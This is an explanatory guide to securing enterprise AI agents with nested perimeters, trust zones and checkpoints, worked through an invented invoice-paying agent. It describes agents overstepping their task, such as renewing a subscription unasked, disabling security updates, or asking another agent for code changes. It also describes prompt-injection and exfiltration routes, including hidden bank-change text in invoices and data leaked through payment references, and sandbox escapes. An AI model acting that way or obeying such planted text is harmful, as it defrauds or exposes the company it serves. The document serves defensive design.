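# Layered security for AI agents in enterprise workflows: nested perimeters, trust zones and checkpoints

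## AI agents in business processes and the security ideas they inherit

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. Companies use agents for multi-step work such as processing invoices and amending customer records. The actions take effect in backend systems, which are the payment, accounting and customer systems that hold a company's official records. A wrong payment request from an agent can move money at once, unlike a wrong answer from a chatbot, which has no effect until a person acts on it.

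Layered security for agents means placing several separate limits between the model and the business systems it uses, so that serious harm requires more than one limit to fail. Some limits contain the whole agent, some separate the data and tools it uses, and others hold a proposed action until a rule or a person clears it. Most of these ideas are older than language models, some by half a century. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance it wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to handle agent security within their existing security frameworks rather than build a separate discipline for it.

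### A worked example

One invented case serves as the example throughout: an accounts-payable agent at a company that receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent makes 8 tool calls for each invoice, or 16,000 a month. A tool call is a structured request to run one operation, such as looking up an order. This agent reads supplier emails, looks up purchase orders and the supplier register (the company's list of its suppliers and their bank accounts), and submits payments. The company has set these rules:

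- Payments up to €5,000 need no approval. Larger ones do.
- Payments to any one supplier may not exceed €10,000 a day.
- All payments together may not exceed €50,000 a day.
- A change to a supplier's bank details always needs approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to rule out paying suppliers. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' heads of security from OpenAI, which sells the technology, treats an invoice agent as an ordinary deployment. The company in the example has in effect taken a middle course, assuming that its limits keep small payments low in risk. That assumption depends on how well its controls enforce the limits.

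### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop, and the software that runs the loop is the harness. It connects the model to its instructions, its context, its tools and the environment in which the tools run. For one invoice the loop goes like this:

1. The company's standing instruction describes the task: match each invoice to an order, and pay it if the two agree.
2. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model receives for this step. It contains the instruction, the supplier's email, the record of earlier steps and a list of available tools.
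3. The model produces an output. Here the output names the order look-up tool and fills in an order number.
4. The harness turns the output into a tool call and sends it to the order system.
5. The order system returns a result, and the harness adds it to the context.
6. The model receives the longer context and produces the next output, which may be another tool call or a statement that the work is finished.

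An agent handling a routine invoice might use its eight calls to open the email, open the attached invoice, fetch the order, fetch the delivery record, list earlier invoices against the same order, fetch the supplier's entry in the register, submit the payment and read back its status. Only submitting the payment changes anything outside the agent, since the other seven calls just read data.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, writes the loop in a notation that shows where a security control can go. At step t the agent collects an observation oₜ from its environment and retrieves relevant memory mₜ. The model π then proposes a candidate action:

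ãₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, mₜ)

The sign ~ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same invoice can lead to different actions on different days. A set of verifiers V then examines the candidate and passes on an action âₜ:

âₜ ← Validate(V, ãₜ)

The system executes âₜ, which changes the environment and the memory for the next step. Any effect on the company's money comes from this executed action, while the model contributes only ãₜ. If a harness forwards each output straight to the tool, there is no validation step, and ãₜ and âₜ are identical. OpenAI warns that a harness does not itself isolate the agent; isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

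Xu also proposes that the loop treat actions differently depending on how reversible they are. A read-only query can run with little checking, while a payment triggers further verification or human confirmation. For the accounts-payable agent, this would put most of the checking on one call in eight.

### One invoice, handled three ways

Companies have methods for controlling employees and methods for controlling software, but neither set suits agents well. OpenAI makes the comparison using a single invoice process, with the complication that a software subscription is about to expire.

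| | Employee | Conventional software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice | Reviews it and submits it | Matches it against fixed rules and processes it | Interprets the request and uses the tools approved for the job |
| A subscription due for renewal | Recognises a new commitment and refers it upwards | Stops, because its rules do not cover the case | May treat renewal as part of the task and attempt the payment |
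| What keeps the work in bounds | An approval policy tied to the person's role | Fixed validation rules | Authority limited to the task, with an independent approval step |

The invoice agent detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be permitted and the amount may be within the agent's limit, but renewing means signing a contract with legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent that task. OpenAI concludes that permission for each part of an action does not amount to permission for the resulting business commitment.

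The rules of the accounts-payable agent show how easily this happens. Suppose the renewal costs €900 and the vendor is already in the supplier register. All four rules allow the payment because it is below €5,000, is far below both daily caps, and changes no bank details. The rules check amounts and changes to bank details, but not whether a payment settles an existing debt or takes on a new one. A rule requiring a matching purchase order would catch the renewal, but only if someone anticipated the need for it.

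OpenAI's example is hypothetical, and it assumes that the employee and the software both behave as they should. Real employees approve things they should have queried, and real payment software will pay the same invoice twice if its rules permit it. Even so, an agent's failures are harder for a designer to foresee. Conventional software follows paths that its developers laid down, so they can at least try to list the ways it goes wrong. An agent can combine permitted tools into a sequence that no one considered, even without an attacker. In OpenAI's example, the renewal follows sensibly from the instruction to keep invoices moving.

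### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Attackers can deliberately cause the same kind of result through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an agent reads. The model may then follow them as if its user had given them. A fraudster might send an invoice with a line in small type saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the reader should update the register and pay the balance today. An employee would see this as a stranger's claim, but the model receives it as text in the same context as the company's own instruction. Developers can mark the source of each piece of text and train models to give the company's instructions priority, but a model may not always follow that priority. According to OpenAI, retrieved documents and tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions do.

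The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompt makes an email-monitoring agent download malware, and it names web search as another way for outside text to enter the agent's context. Security writers call such attacks indirect prompt injection because the attacker works through material the agent retrieves instead of prompting it directly. The text a tool returns to the model can also contain instructions, and even a persuasively worded tool description can make an agent choose one tool over another.

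The agencies recommend filters that look for malicious instructions, but claim only that good input management partially mitigates the risks. OpenAI therefore sets a different test: untrusted content must not be able to authorise a sensitive action, whatever the model has read. In the worked example, the false bank details can lead to a request to change the register. That request then waits for approval, provided the approval rule runs in software outside the model and isn't just written in the model's instructions.

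A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what Hardy, its author, called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a system directory and had permission to write files there because it kept usage statistics in one of them. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing file with its output.

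No component broke its rules. The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to indicate which it was using for each file.

An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it acts with company permissions on text from outside. A supplier cannot pay itself from the company's account, but an email from the supplier may be enough to make the agent send the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imagined procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviewed those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses crafted requests to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent is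 trusted, these actions look legitimate in the audit log, which delays detection.

Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Prompt injection is a way for an outsider to influence a program, while the confused deputy problem concerns whose authority the program then uses. Hardy's compiler executed its code correctly and read no disguised instructions, so better detection of malicious text would not have protected the billing file, but checking the user's own right to that file would have.

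### Principles from earlier computer security

Fifty years ago the usual defence was a single outer barrier. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the United States Air Force, describes how operators surrounded a computer and its users with physical and procedural protection, and cleared every user for the most secret material on the machine. This removed the insider threat by definition. It stopped working once people with different clearances had to share one computer and write their own programs on it, because a malicious user was then already inside the barrier with a valid account, as an agent with a valid login is now.

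Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. He applied these three requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory but suspended that check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor failed the third, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse completely. A payment limit written only into an AI agent's instructions fails all three requirements.

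Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) collected eight design principles, two of which recur constantly in writing on agents. One is least privilege, which requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Engineers now use the term "blast radius" for the harm that remains possible with all controls in place. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold any given privilege and need to be audited. Under this principle, the accounts-payable agent can read orders but not create them.

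Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the remembered result stays in force after someone withdraws the permission. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same fault in a customer-support agent that relies on stored authorisation decisions. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's components can invoke account functions that should require a fresh check each time.

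Two of the other principles matter for approvals. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single deception is enough. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule tends to block legitimate work, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets things through unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder considered none of the eight principles absolute, and regarded a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

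Network segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them, so that an intruder in one part does not automatically reach the others. It limits lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first machine to more valuable ones. In the customer-support case, the attacker moves from the support agent to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates their environments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating high-risk agents from the rest and denying agents write access to logs.

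Defence in depth uses several overlapping controls so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system. For agents, the same agencies recommend strict limits on what one agent may hand to another, and controls wherever information enters or leaves, including user inputs, tool calls and the model's own processing. OpenAI similarly argues for layering on the grounds that no single control can determine that an action is safe. Instructions can improve the model's output, isolation can contain what runs, and the payment system can enforce a limit on amounts, but each leaves gaps for the others to cover. The benefit depends on the controls failing separately, and two filters built on the same model may well miss the same email.

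Under zero trust, nothing is trusted just because it is inside the company's network. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) assume that an attacker is already present. Each request for a resource is therefore evaluated separately, and logging in to one resource does not automatically give access to another. They describe guiding principles rather than a single architecture, and expect most organisations to combine zero trust with older perimeter defences.

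In NIST's definition, a policy decision point "computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies", and a policy enforcement point carries out those decisions when a request arrives. When the accounts-payable agent asks to pay €6,000, the decision point compares the request with the €5,000 limit and determines that the payment needs approval. The enforcement point, which stands in front of the payment system, holds the request until the payment is approved.

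How much an enforcement point protects depends on where it is placed. Rose and colleagues use the example of an airport, where passengers pass one security check and then mix freely in the departure area. They call such an area an implicit trust zone, in which everyone is trusted to the level set by the last check. That check can't control what happens inside the zone, so they recommend making these zones as small as possible by moving the checks closer to the resource. For example, a check in front of the payment system applies to each payment an agent makes, while a check at the agent's morning login doesn't cover any of the payments it makes later that day.

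### Layers, rings, domains and zones

Writers on this subject use a few terms in different senses. OpenAI writes about layers and boundaries. The Australian Signals Directorate uses "domains" and "enclaves" for separated groups of agents. Saltzer and Schroeder define a domain as the set of objects that a user or program can directly access at a given moment, so their term refers to permissions, not a place. Operating system designers have long used "rings" for nested levels of privilege within one machine.

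From here on, "nested perimeters", also called "concentric domains", are boundaries set one inside another, each of which enforces its own limit even if another fails. A trust zone is a group of data, tools or agents under the same security rules, with controlled crossings between it and other groups. Being inside a zone is not enough to make a member trusted. A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a control allows, denies or changes a proposed step, or sends it for approval, before the work continues. "Layer" is the general word for any of these.

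A single payment can involve perimeters, trust zones and checkpoints. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads an invoice for €4,000 and submits the payment. The outer perimeter determines whether the agent's machine can reach the payment system. The request passes from the zone that holds supplier email, which anyone can write to, into the zone that holds the payment tools. At the checkpoint in front of the payment system, a rule compares €4,000 with the €5,000 limit and with what the company has already paid that day.

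## Working out what an agent can reach and the worst it can complete

Before placing any perimeter or checkpoint, a designer has to know what the agent can reach and how much harm it could do there. The designer first lists everything the agent reads, holds and can act on, then traces each route by which an outsider's text could lead to a payment, a changed record or a leak.

### Taking the inventory

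OpenAI advises companies to list every agent they run, pilots included, with its owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. For the accounts-payable agent, the list might read:

- Inputs: supplier emails and the invoices attached to them, orders, delivery records, earlier invoices, register entries, payment statuses, and the tool descriptions in the model's context.
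- Data: suppliers' bank accounts and the prices the company pays.
- Tools: the look-ups, the payment submission, and a request to change a register entry.
- Credentials: logins for the mailbox, the order system, the supplier register and the payment system.
- Outbound destinations: suppliers' bank accounts, and the model provider's servers if the model runs there, since the harness sends them the context.

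The list should record everything each permission allows, including actions the agent has never taken. The payment login might let its holder add a new payee, even though no current tool offers that action. Permissions can also grow without anyone deciding to extend them. A connector, the software that links an agent to another system, may only read data today but gain a write action in its next update. OpenAI recommends blocking such new actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them.

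The designer also marks which inputs an outsider can influence. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy head of security, treats as untrusted anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. By this test, at least three of the eight calls for a routine invoice return untrusted text, because a supplier wrote the email, the attached invoice and the earlier invoices. A fourth does too if an outside carrier fills in the delivery record it returns.

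### Following a path to its effect

A consequential action is one whose effect is costly, regulated, external or hard to reverse. OpenAI recommends tracing each path from low-trust input to such an action and identifying an independent control that limits the effect even if the model does what the attacker wants. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may well try to follow them. The harm never reaches production, because the repository's rules reject unsafe changes and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it.

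In the worked example, the approval rule stops a fraudster who needs to change the bank details in the register. But if the payment tool accepts an account number from the agent, the agent can copy the fraudster's number from the invoice into the payment. The approval rule then doesn't apply, because the register hasn't changed, and a payment of €4,900 goes out. To prevent this, the payment system has to take the account number only from the register.

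### Three measures of reach

OpenAI uses three measures to compare agents. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, what it can do with them, and where it can send information or money. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the enforced controls have worked. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

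The accounts-payable agent's maximum completed effect is more than €5,000, the largest payment it can make without approval. Nobody has to make a decision between one such payment and the next, so the agent can keep making them up to the €50,000 daily cap and start again the following day.

Approvals can also make an agent's blast radius look smaller than it is. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It reads sensitive records, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. By then, the records' contents are already in the agent's context, and perhaps in its logs and on the model provider's servers. If the agent can also search the web, it can put a customer's details into a search query that no one reviews. Rejecting the draft doesn't bring the information back. The company therefore has to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

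### Dangerous combinations

Some permissions are fairly safe on their own but dangerous in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use an agent with all three to fetch private data and send it out. The third is easy to overlook. Even a tool that loads images from the web is enough, because an image's address can contain the stolen text.

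One of his examples is the connector that links agents to GitHub, a service where developers store code. This connector alone supplied the whole trifecta, because an agent could use it to read public problem reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

Vendors sell filters that they say catch about 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. If each malicious email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Models have become harder to fool since Willison wrote, and Clinton reports that attack success rates keep falling, though not to zero.

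Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, which starts with an empty context, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them.

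Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can stop the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by denying it access to private data, or by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Preventing an agent from sending data out can take more than one control. For a travel assistant that reads the web and holds a customer's private details, Meta requires confirmation of every booking and also stops the assistant from visiting web addresses it has constructed itself.

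### Where the rules are too coarse

The accounts-payable agent has all three of Meta's properties, since it reads supplier emails, can access bank details and makes payments. Meta's version covers fraud that needs only a payment, because a payment changes state. Willison's trifecta concerns data theft, so an agent that sends no email might look safer by that test alone. But this agent may still have a way to send data out, since bank transfers usually carry a short reference that the payee can read. An injected instruction could make the agent put another supplier's bank details there.

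Applied strictly, the Rule of Two conflicts with the company's decision to let payments up to €5,000 through without approval, unless another reliable check validates those payments. Meta doesn't specify which checks would qualify. A cap seems unlikely to qualify, because it limits the size of a wrong payment without detecting that the payment is wrong. A fixed comparison of the invoice with the order, the delivery record and the bank account in the register is more likely to.

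Each property is also treated as either present or absent, so a payment of €40 counts the same as one of €4,000, and access to one supplier's entry counts the same as access to the entire register. Removing a property completely is also hard. Accepting invoices only from registered suppliers does not fully remove [A], because a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's mailbox writes from a registered address. Starting a new session may not help either if the agent reads notes it saved in an earlier one, because a note about a supplier can carry the attacker's text into a session that supposedly handles no untrusted input.

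An agent can satisfy the rule and still do harm without an attacker being involved. An agent that read only the company's own records could still make the unwanted €900 subscription renewal. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Designers can best use the rule to identify agents with all three properties for closer study, but they can infer little about the size of a possible loss from the fact that an agent lacks one of them.

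### The advice of six national agencies

In May 2026 the six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorted the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices at set-up, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts.
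- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, as when one agent accepts another's invented output as fact.
- Accountability risks arise when a decision passes through so many agents and scattered logs that nobody can tell which one caused a wrong payment.

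The agencies illustrate privilege risks with the procurement agent described earlier. The company had given the agent broad access to reduce friction, and other agents trusted its output. The attacker entered through a tool that was low-risk only when considered alone, so an inventory should rate each tool by the reach of the agent that uses it.

Another of their scenarios exposes a gap in the Rule of Two. An agent that installs software updates has write access across the file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee has no right to delete logs. A designer who counts employees' requests as trusted input would find only two of Meta's properties and approve the design.

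The agencies want organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. People must decide in advance which actions are high-impact, with no input from the agent. The agencies also advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and suggest first considering whether a simpler process would do. In a shorter companion document, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, advises organisations not to deploy an agent if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

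The accounts-payable agent would struggle to meet the broader advice even with small payments, because suppliers' bank details are sensitive. Yet software companies are selling agents for this work, and they differ on where a person must step in. Coupa, which makes purchasing software, said in August 2026 that its agent had assembled 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in five weeks. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that a person or a separate system must still release the money. On Coupa's figures, a decision to release one batch covers an average of about 171 payments, worth $1.4 million in total.

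Tipalti, a competitor, gives its agent more autonomy. Its press release, PYMNTS's *Tipalti Advances Agentic AI with New AP Agent to Bring Greater Autonomy*, describes an agent that connects invoice capture, approvals and payments, and lets customers choose which activities it handles without human approval. ApprovalMax's agent, by contrast, shows approvers unusual changes in a supplier's bills but cannot approve, reject or alter a bill. The company's finance chief argues in The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals* that software cannot take over a person's responsibility for a wrong payment they approved. All three companies are describing their own products, and none of these accounts contains independent evidence of how often the agents make mistakes.

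### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton thinks refusal carries risks too. If the security team says no, he argues, employees connect agents on their own, with no monitoring and usually no way to switch them off. He offers no figures for this, and his employer sells agents. His alternative is to assess each proposed use with four questions:

1. What untrusted content does the agent take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
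3. How large is the blast radius, estimated as scope times severity?
4. Can the company see what the agent does, and tell its actions from those of its users?

Clinton applies the questions to an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report afterwards, and it took in nothing from outside the company. The worst outcome his team could come up with was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. The company's security monitoring system recorded every action.

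In November 2025 the team replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the engineer on call arrived. It then messaged another agent on Slack, one that could write code, to request a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production, so the existing controls held. Clinton concludes that designers should base limits on the access an agent has rather than on what the current model seems able to do.

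The case also shows that an inventory can miss what an agent can reach through other agents. Being able to post messages in Slack gave this agent access to everything that another agent would do on request. The case fits poorly with Clinton's claim that agent-specific risk is near zero when an agent takes in no untrusted content. This agent took in none and still did something its designers had not planned for. The outcome was harmless because of what the second agent could do and who reviewed its work.

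### Putting a ceiling on the loss

Under Clinton's approach, a company may accept the accounts-payable agent if it can bound the harm. For payments, the arithmetic is simple. If C is the daily cap and n is the number of daily cap periods before someone notices the misuse and stops the agent, the total loss L satisfies:

L ≤ C × n

With a daily cap of €50,000 and misuse that lasts two days, the agent can pay out at most €100,000. This limit holds only if software outside the agent enforces the cap. If the cap exists only in the model's instructions, an injected instruction may override it, and the agent could then pay out as much as the account holds or the bank allows.

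The maximum loss also depends on how the payment system counts days. If the cap resets at midnight, a fraud that runs from Monday noon to Wednesday noon spans three calendar days and could reach €150,000. A cap over any rolling 24 hours limits it to €100,000.

To reach the ceiling without triggering approvals, an attacker would need to get at least ten payments a day through, spread over at least five suppliers, because of the company's other limits. A single dishonest supplier could take €20,000 in two days. These lower figures assume that the payment system takes account numbers from the register, which closes the shorter path described earlier.

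The two days are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. Over 67 days, the same daily cap would allow losses of €3.35 million. The Ponemon figure covers the whole time to containment and concerns insiders in general, so it is not a forecast for a closely monitored payment agent. Clinton's question about monitoring still belongs in the assessment because the answer determines n. Anthropic expected to spot unexpected actions by its incident agent within minutes. If the company in the example did the same, it would lose no more than one day's cap.

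The formula covers payments only. It puts no limit on how many bank details the agent could disclose in two days, or on the cost of a contract that begins with a €900 payment. Those effects need boundaries of their own. The designer of the accounts-payable agent should now be able to fill in a table like this one:

| Input | Path | Possible effect | Reversibility | Boundary needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
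| Email announcing new bank details | Agent requests a change to the register | Later payments go to a fraudster | Staff can correct the entry, but may not recover money already paid | Approval of every change, enforced outside the model |
| Invoice showing a different account number | Agent copies the number into a payment | Up to €5,000 per payment goes to a fraudster | Hard to reverse | Payment system uses only account numbers from the register |
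| False or duplicate invoice from a registered supplier | Agent treats it as valid and pays | Up to €10,000 a day to that supplier | Depends on the supplier's cooperation | Fixed match with order, delivery and earlier payments; caps in the payment system |
| Hidden text asking for other suppliers' details | Agent looks them up and puts them in a payment reference | Disclosure of bank details or prices | Irreversible | Look-ups limited to the current supplier; fixed format for references |
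| Notice that a subscription is about to lapse | Agent treats renewal as part of its task | A new contract | Depends on the contract's terms | Matching purchase order; separate approval of new commitments |
| Result from a compromised or updated tool | Agent follows the text and uses its other tools | Anything its credentials permit, including payments up to the daily cap | Varies with the action | Narrow credentials; review of tool changes before use |

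## Setting nested perimeters around the agent and the assets

After working out which boundaries the agent needs, the designer decides where to put them. Boundaries can be nested in two ways, which people often confuse because both are drawn as concentric circles. In containment, the agent sits at the centre and each boundary limits what gets out. In a design based on protection rings, the most sensitive resource sits at the centre and the agent needs more privilege to move inward.

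"Inner" therefore has opposite meanings in the two designs. The company's payment system lies at the outer edge of the accounts-payable agent's containment, but near the centre of a ring design. Containment limits the damage from an agent that someone has already manipulated, while rings determine which agents may use which operations. A company can use both, but an agent with access to an inner ring still needs containment.

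### Where OpenAI and Microsoft place controls

OpenAI lists five places for controls. Controls on the model and the software that coordinates it guide the agent's planning and prompt it to ask for help. Controls between the agent and its tools compare each proposed action with the task. Controls on the runtime and network restrict what can execute and which destinations it can reach, and controls at the affected system or data enforce limits there. The fifth is detection and response, which finds unsafe activity so that someone can intervene. OpenAI's general rule is to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment threshold belongs in the payment system.

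Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* describes four layers. The model layer shapes how the agent reasons, and the safety system layer filters content and keeps logs. The application layer sets the agent's tools, permissions and workflow, including when a person must step in. The positioning layer covers what users are told the system can and cannot do. This may keep them from relying on it too much, but it does not restrain the agent.

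Microsoft considers the application layer decisive because it is the only one that an agent's builders fully control. It warns them against an "everything agent" with many tools and loosely defined duties, and recommends several narrow agents that start with no permissions. The argument about control suits a company that buys its model and safety filters. But a company that also runs its own payment system controls that too, and a limit set there still works if an attacker takes over the agent's software, so OpenAI's rule protects payments better.

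### Instructions, model and harness

The company's instructions and the model's training form the innermost perimeter. They prevent many ordinary mistakes, such as paying an invoice that plainly doesn't match its order. They cannot verify that a supplier's email is genuine, and a well-written prompt injection may override them. If this perimeter fails, the agent proposes a harmful action, but the action has not yet taken effect.

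The harness can refuse to forward the proposal, for example when the accounts-payable agent tries to look up a supplier in the register who is unrelated to the current invoice. It can also limit what the agent can propose, such as by offering it a payment tool with no field for an account number. OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls like these from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action and recommends referring it to a person. OpenAI advises against relying on an advisory check alone to prevent something that must never happen automatically.

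A harness can monitor the tool calls that pass through it, but not necessarily what a program does after a call has started it. If a tool runs scripts, a single permitted call can read files, open connections and start other programs. OpenAI warns that such a tool, combined with unrestricted network access, can bypass higher-level controls. When the harness fails, the agent can do anything its process is allowed to do, so the next perimeter has to restrict the process.

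### The process and file sandbox

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files a program can open and what it can ask of the operating system. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how OpenShell, a runtime from the chip company Nvidia, does this:

1. A small program called a broker starts the agent inside the sandbox and restricts the file paths it can use.
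2. When the agent tries to open a network connection, the broker intercepts the attempt and passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox.
3. The supervisor compares the destination with the company's policy.
4. If the policy permits the connection, the supervisor adds any login it needs, opens the connection itself and relays the data.
5. A separate barrier blocks every other network route out of the sandbox.

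This arrangement lets the agent use a login without holding the password, so an injected instruction cannot make the agent reveal it. However, the sandbox does not evaluate the business content of what the agent handles, so it lets the agent open fraudulent invoices as well as genuine ones.

Sandboxes can also have security flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test that plants known weaknesses in containers, a common type of sandbox. Capable models could find and exploit these weaknesses, which include configuration mistakes, excess privileges and operating system flaws. The test does not measure how many companies have containers with such weaknesses.

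An escape is especially damaging if it also gives the agent control of the supervisor, because the agent can then change the policy and the logs. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore put the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, and use a processor feature to isolate each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host computer. The agent's machine can access files and the network only by sending requests to the supervisor's machine, so the policy still applies even if the agent takes over its own operating system.

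In their tests, this slowed file operations and short messages by less than 15%, but it cut network bandwidth by half or more. An agent that handles invoices exchanges small messages, so it would probably lose little performance. The tests ran on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware, and versions for AMD and Intel processors are still future work. The protection also depends on the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's machine staying secure.

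### Network and egress control

Egress control restricts where the agent's environment can send data. The accounts-payable agent needs to reach the mailbox, the order system, the supplier register, the payment system and the model provider, so the company can block all other connections. This prevents the agent from sending the register to an unknown server or downloading a program from one.

A list of permitted destinations does not show what the agent sends to them. An attacker with an account at the company's model provider might get the agent to upload stolen files to that account over a permitted connection. A supervisor could block this by accepting only the company's own login for that provider. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude the misuse of authorised services from their guarantees.

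If egress control fails, data may leak and be impossible to recover. Airlock still protects the logins, because they stay on the supervisor's machine even if the agent finds another way onto the network. The payment system's limits also still apply.

### Limits at the backend system

The payment system is the last perimeter around the agent's payments. It enforces the €5,000 approval threshold and the daily caps whether a request results from a model error, a harness fault or a program that has escaped the sandbox. It has data on amounts, dates and account numbers but not on what led the agent to pay, so a false invoice within the limits can get through. If the payment system's limits fail, the company has to rely on the bank's limits, or on detecting the payment and recovering the money.

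The supplier register needs its own limit on how many entries the agent may read, to contain leaks through look-ups. OpenAI adds that when any of these boundaries blocks a task, operators should know which one it was and what evidence would justify an exception. Otherwise staff may turn to tools with fewer controls.

### AgentWard's five lifecycle layers

*AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) arranges controls by stage of the agent's work instead of by distance from the model. Its prototype is for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can load add-ons called skills and keep memory between sessions.

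| Stage | Layer | Boundary it guards | What the prototype looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Foundation Scan | Between the agent and the components it loads | Malicious skills and unsafe settings |
| Input | Input Sanitization | Between instructions and data | Injected instructions in tool results |
| Memory | Cognition Protection | Between temporary and lasting information | Suspicious changes to memory files |
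| Decision | Decision Alignment | Between the user's intent and the agent's plan | Responses that a reviewing language model judges unsafe |
| Execution | Execution Control | Between the agent and its environment | Patterns typical of dangerous commands |

Arranging controls this way draws attention to initialisation and memory, which designers can miss if they think only about the agent's outputs. For example, a saved note about a supplier's new bank can influence payments weeks after the email that prompted it. Zhang and colleagues want fixed rules for initialisation and execution, where mistakes can be most concrete, and think a model's judgement is useful in the three stages between them.

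The layers also pass warnings to each other. In one of the two case studies, a user installs a skill with a harmless description and hidden instructions to collect credentials. The Foundation Scan layer detects the mismatch but doesn't have enough evidence to block the skill, so it records a warning. Later, during a routine programming task, the agent moves towards reading a sensitive file and preparing to send it out. The Decision Alignment layer compares this plan with the user's request and the earlier warning, and the Execution Control layer then tightens the agent's permissions and blocks the file access.

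In the second case, the agent encounters an injected instruction on a web page. The Cognition Protection layer blocks the agent from writing the instruction into its memory files, where a later session would read it. If the instruction got through, Execution Control could still block the resulting command.

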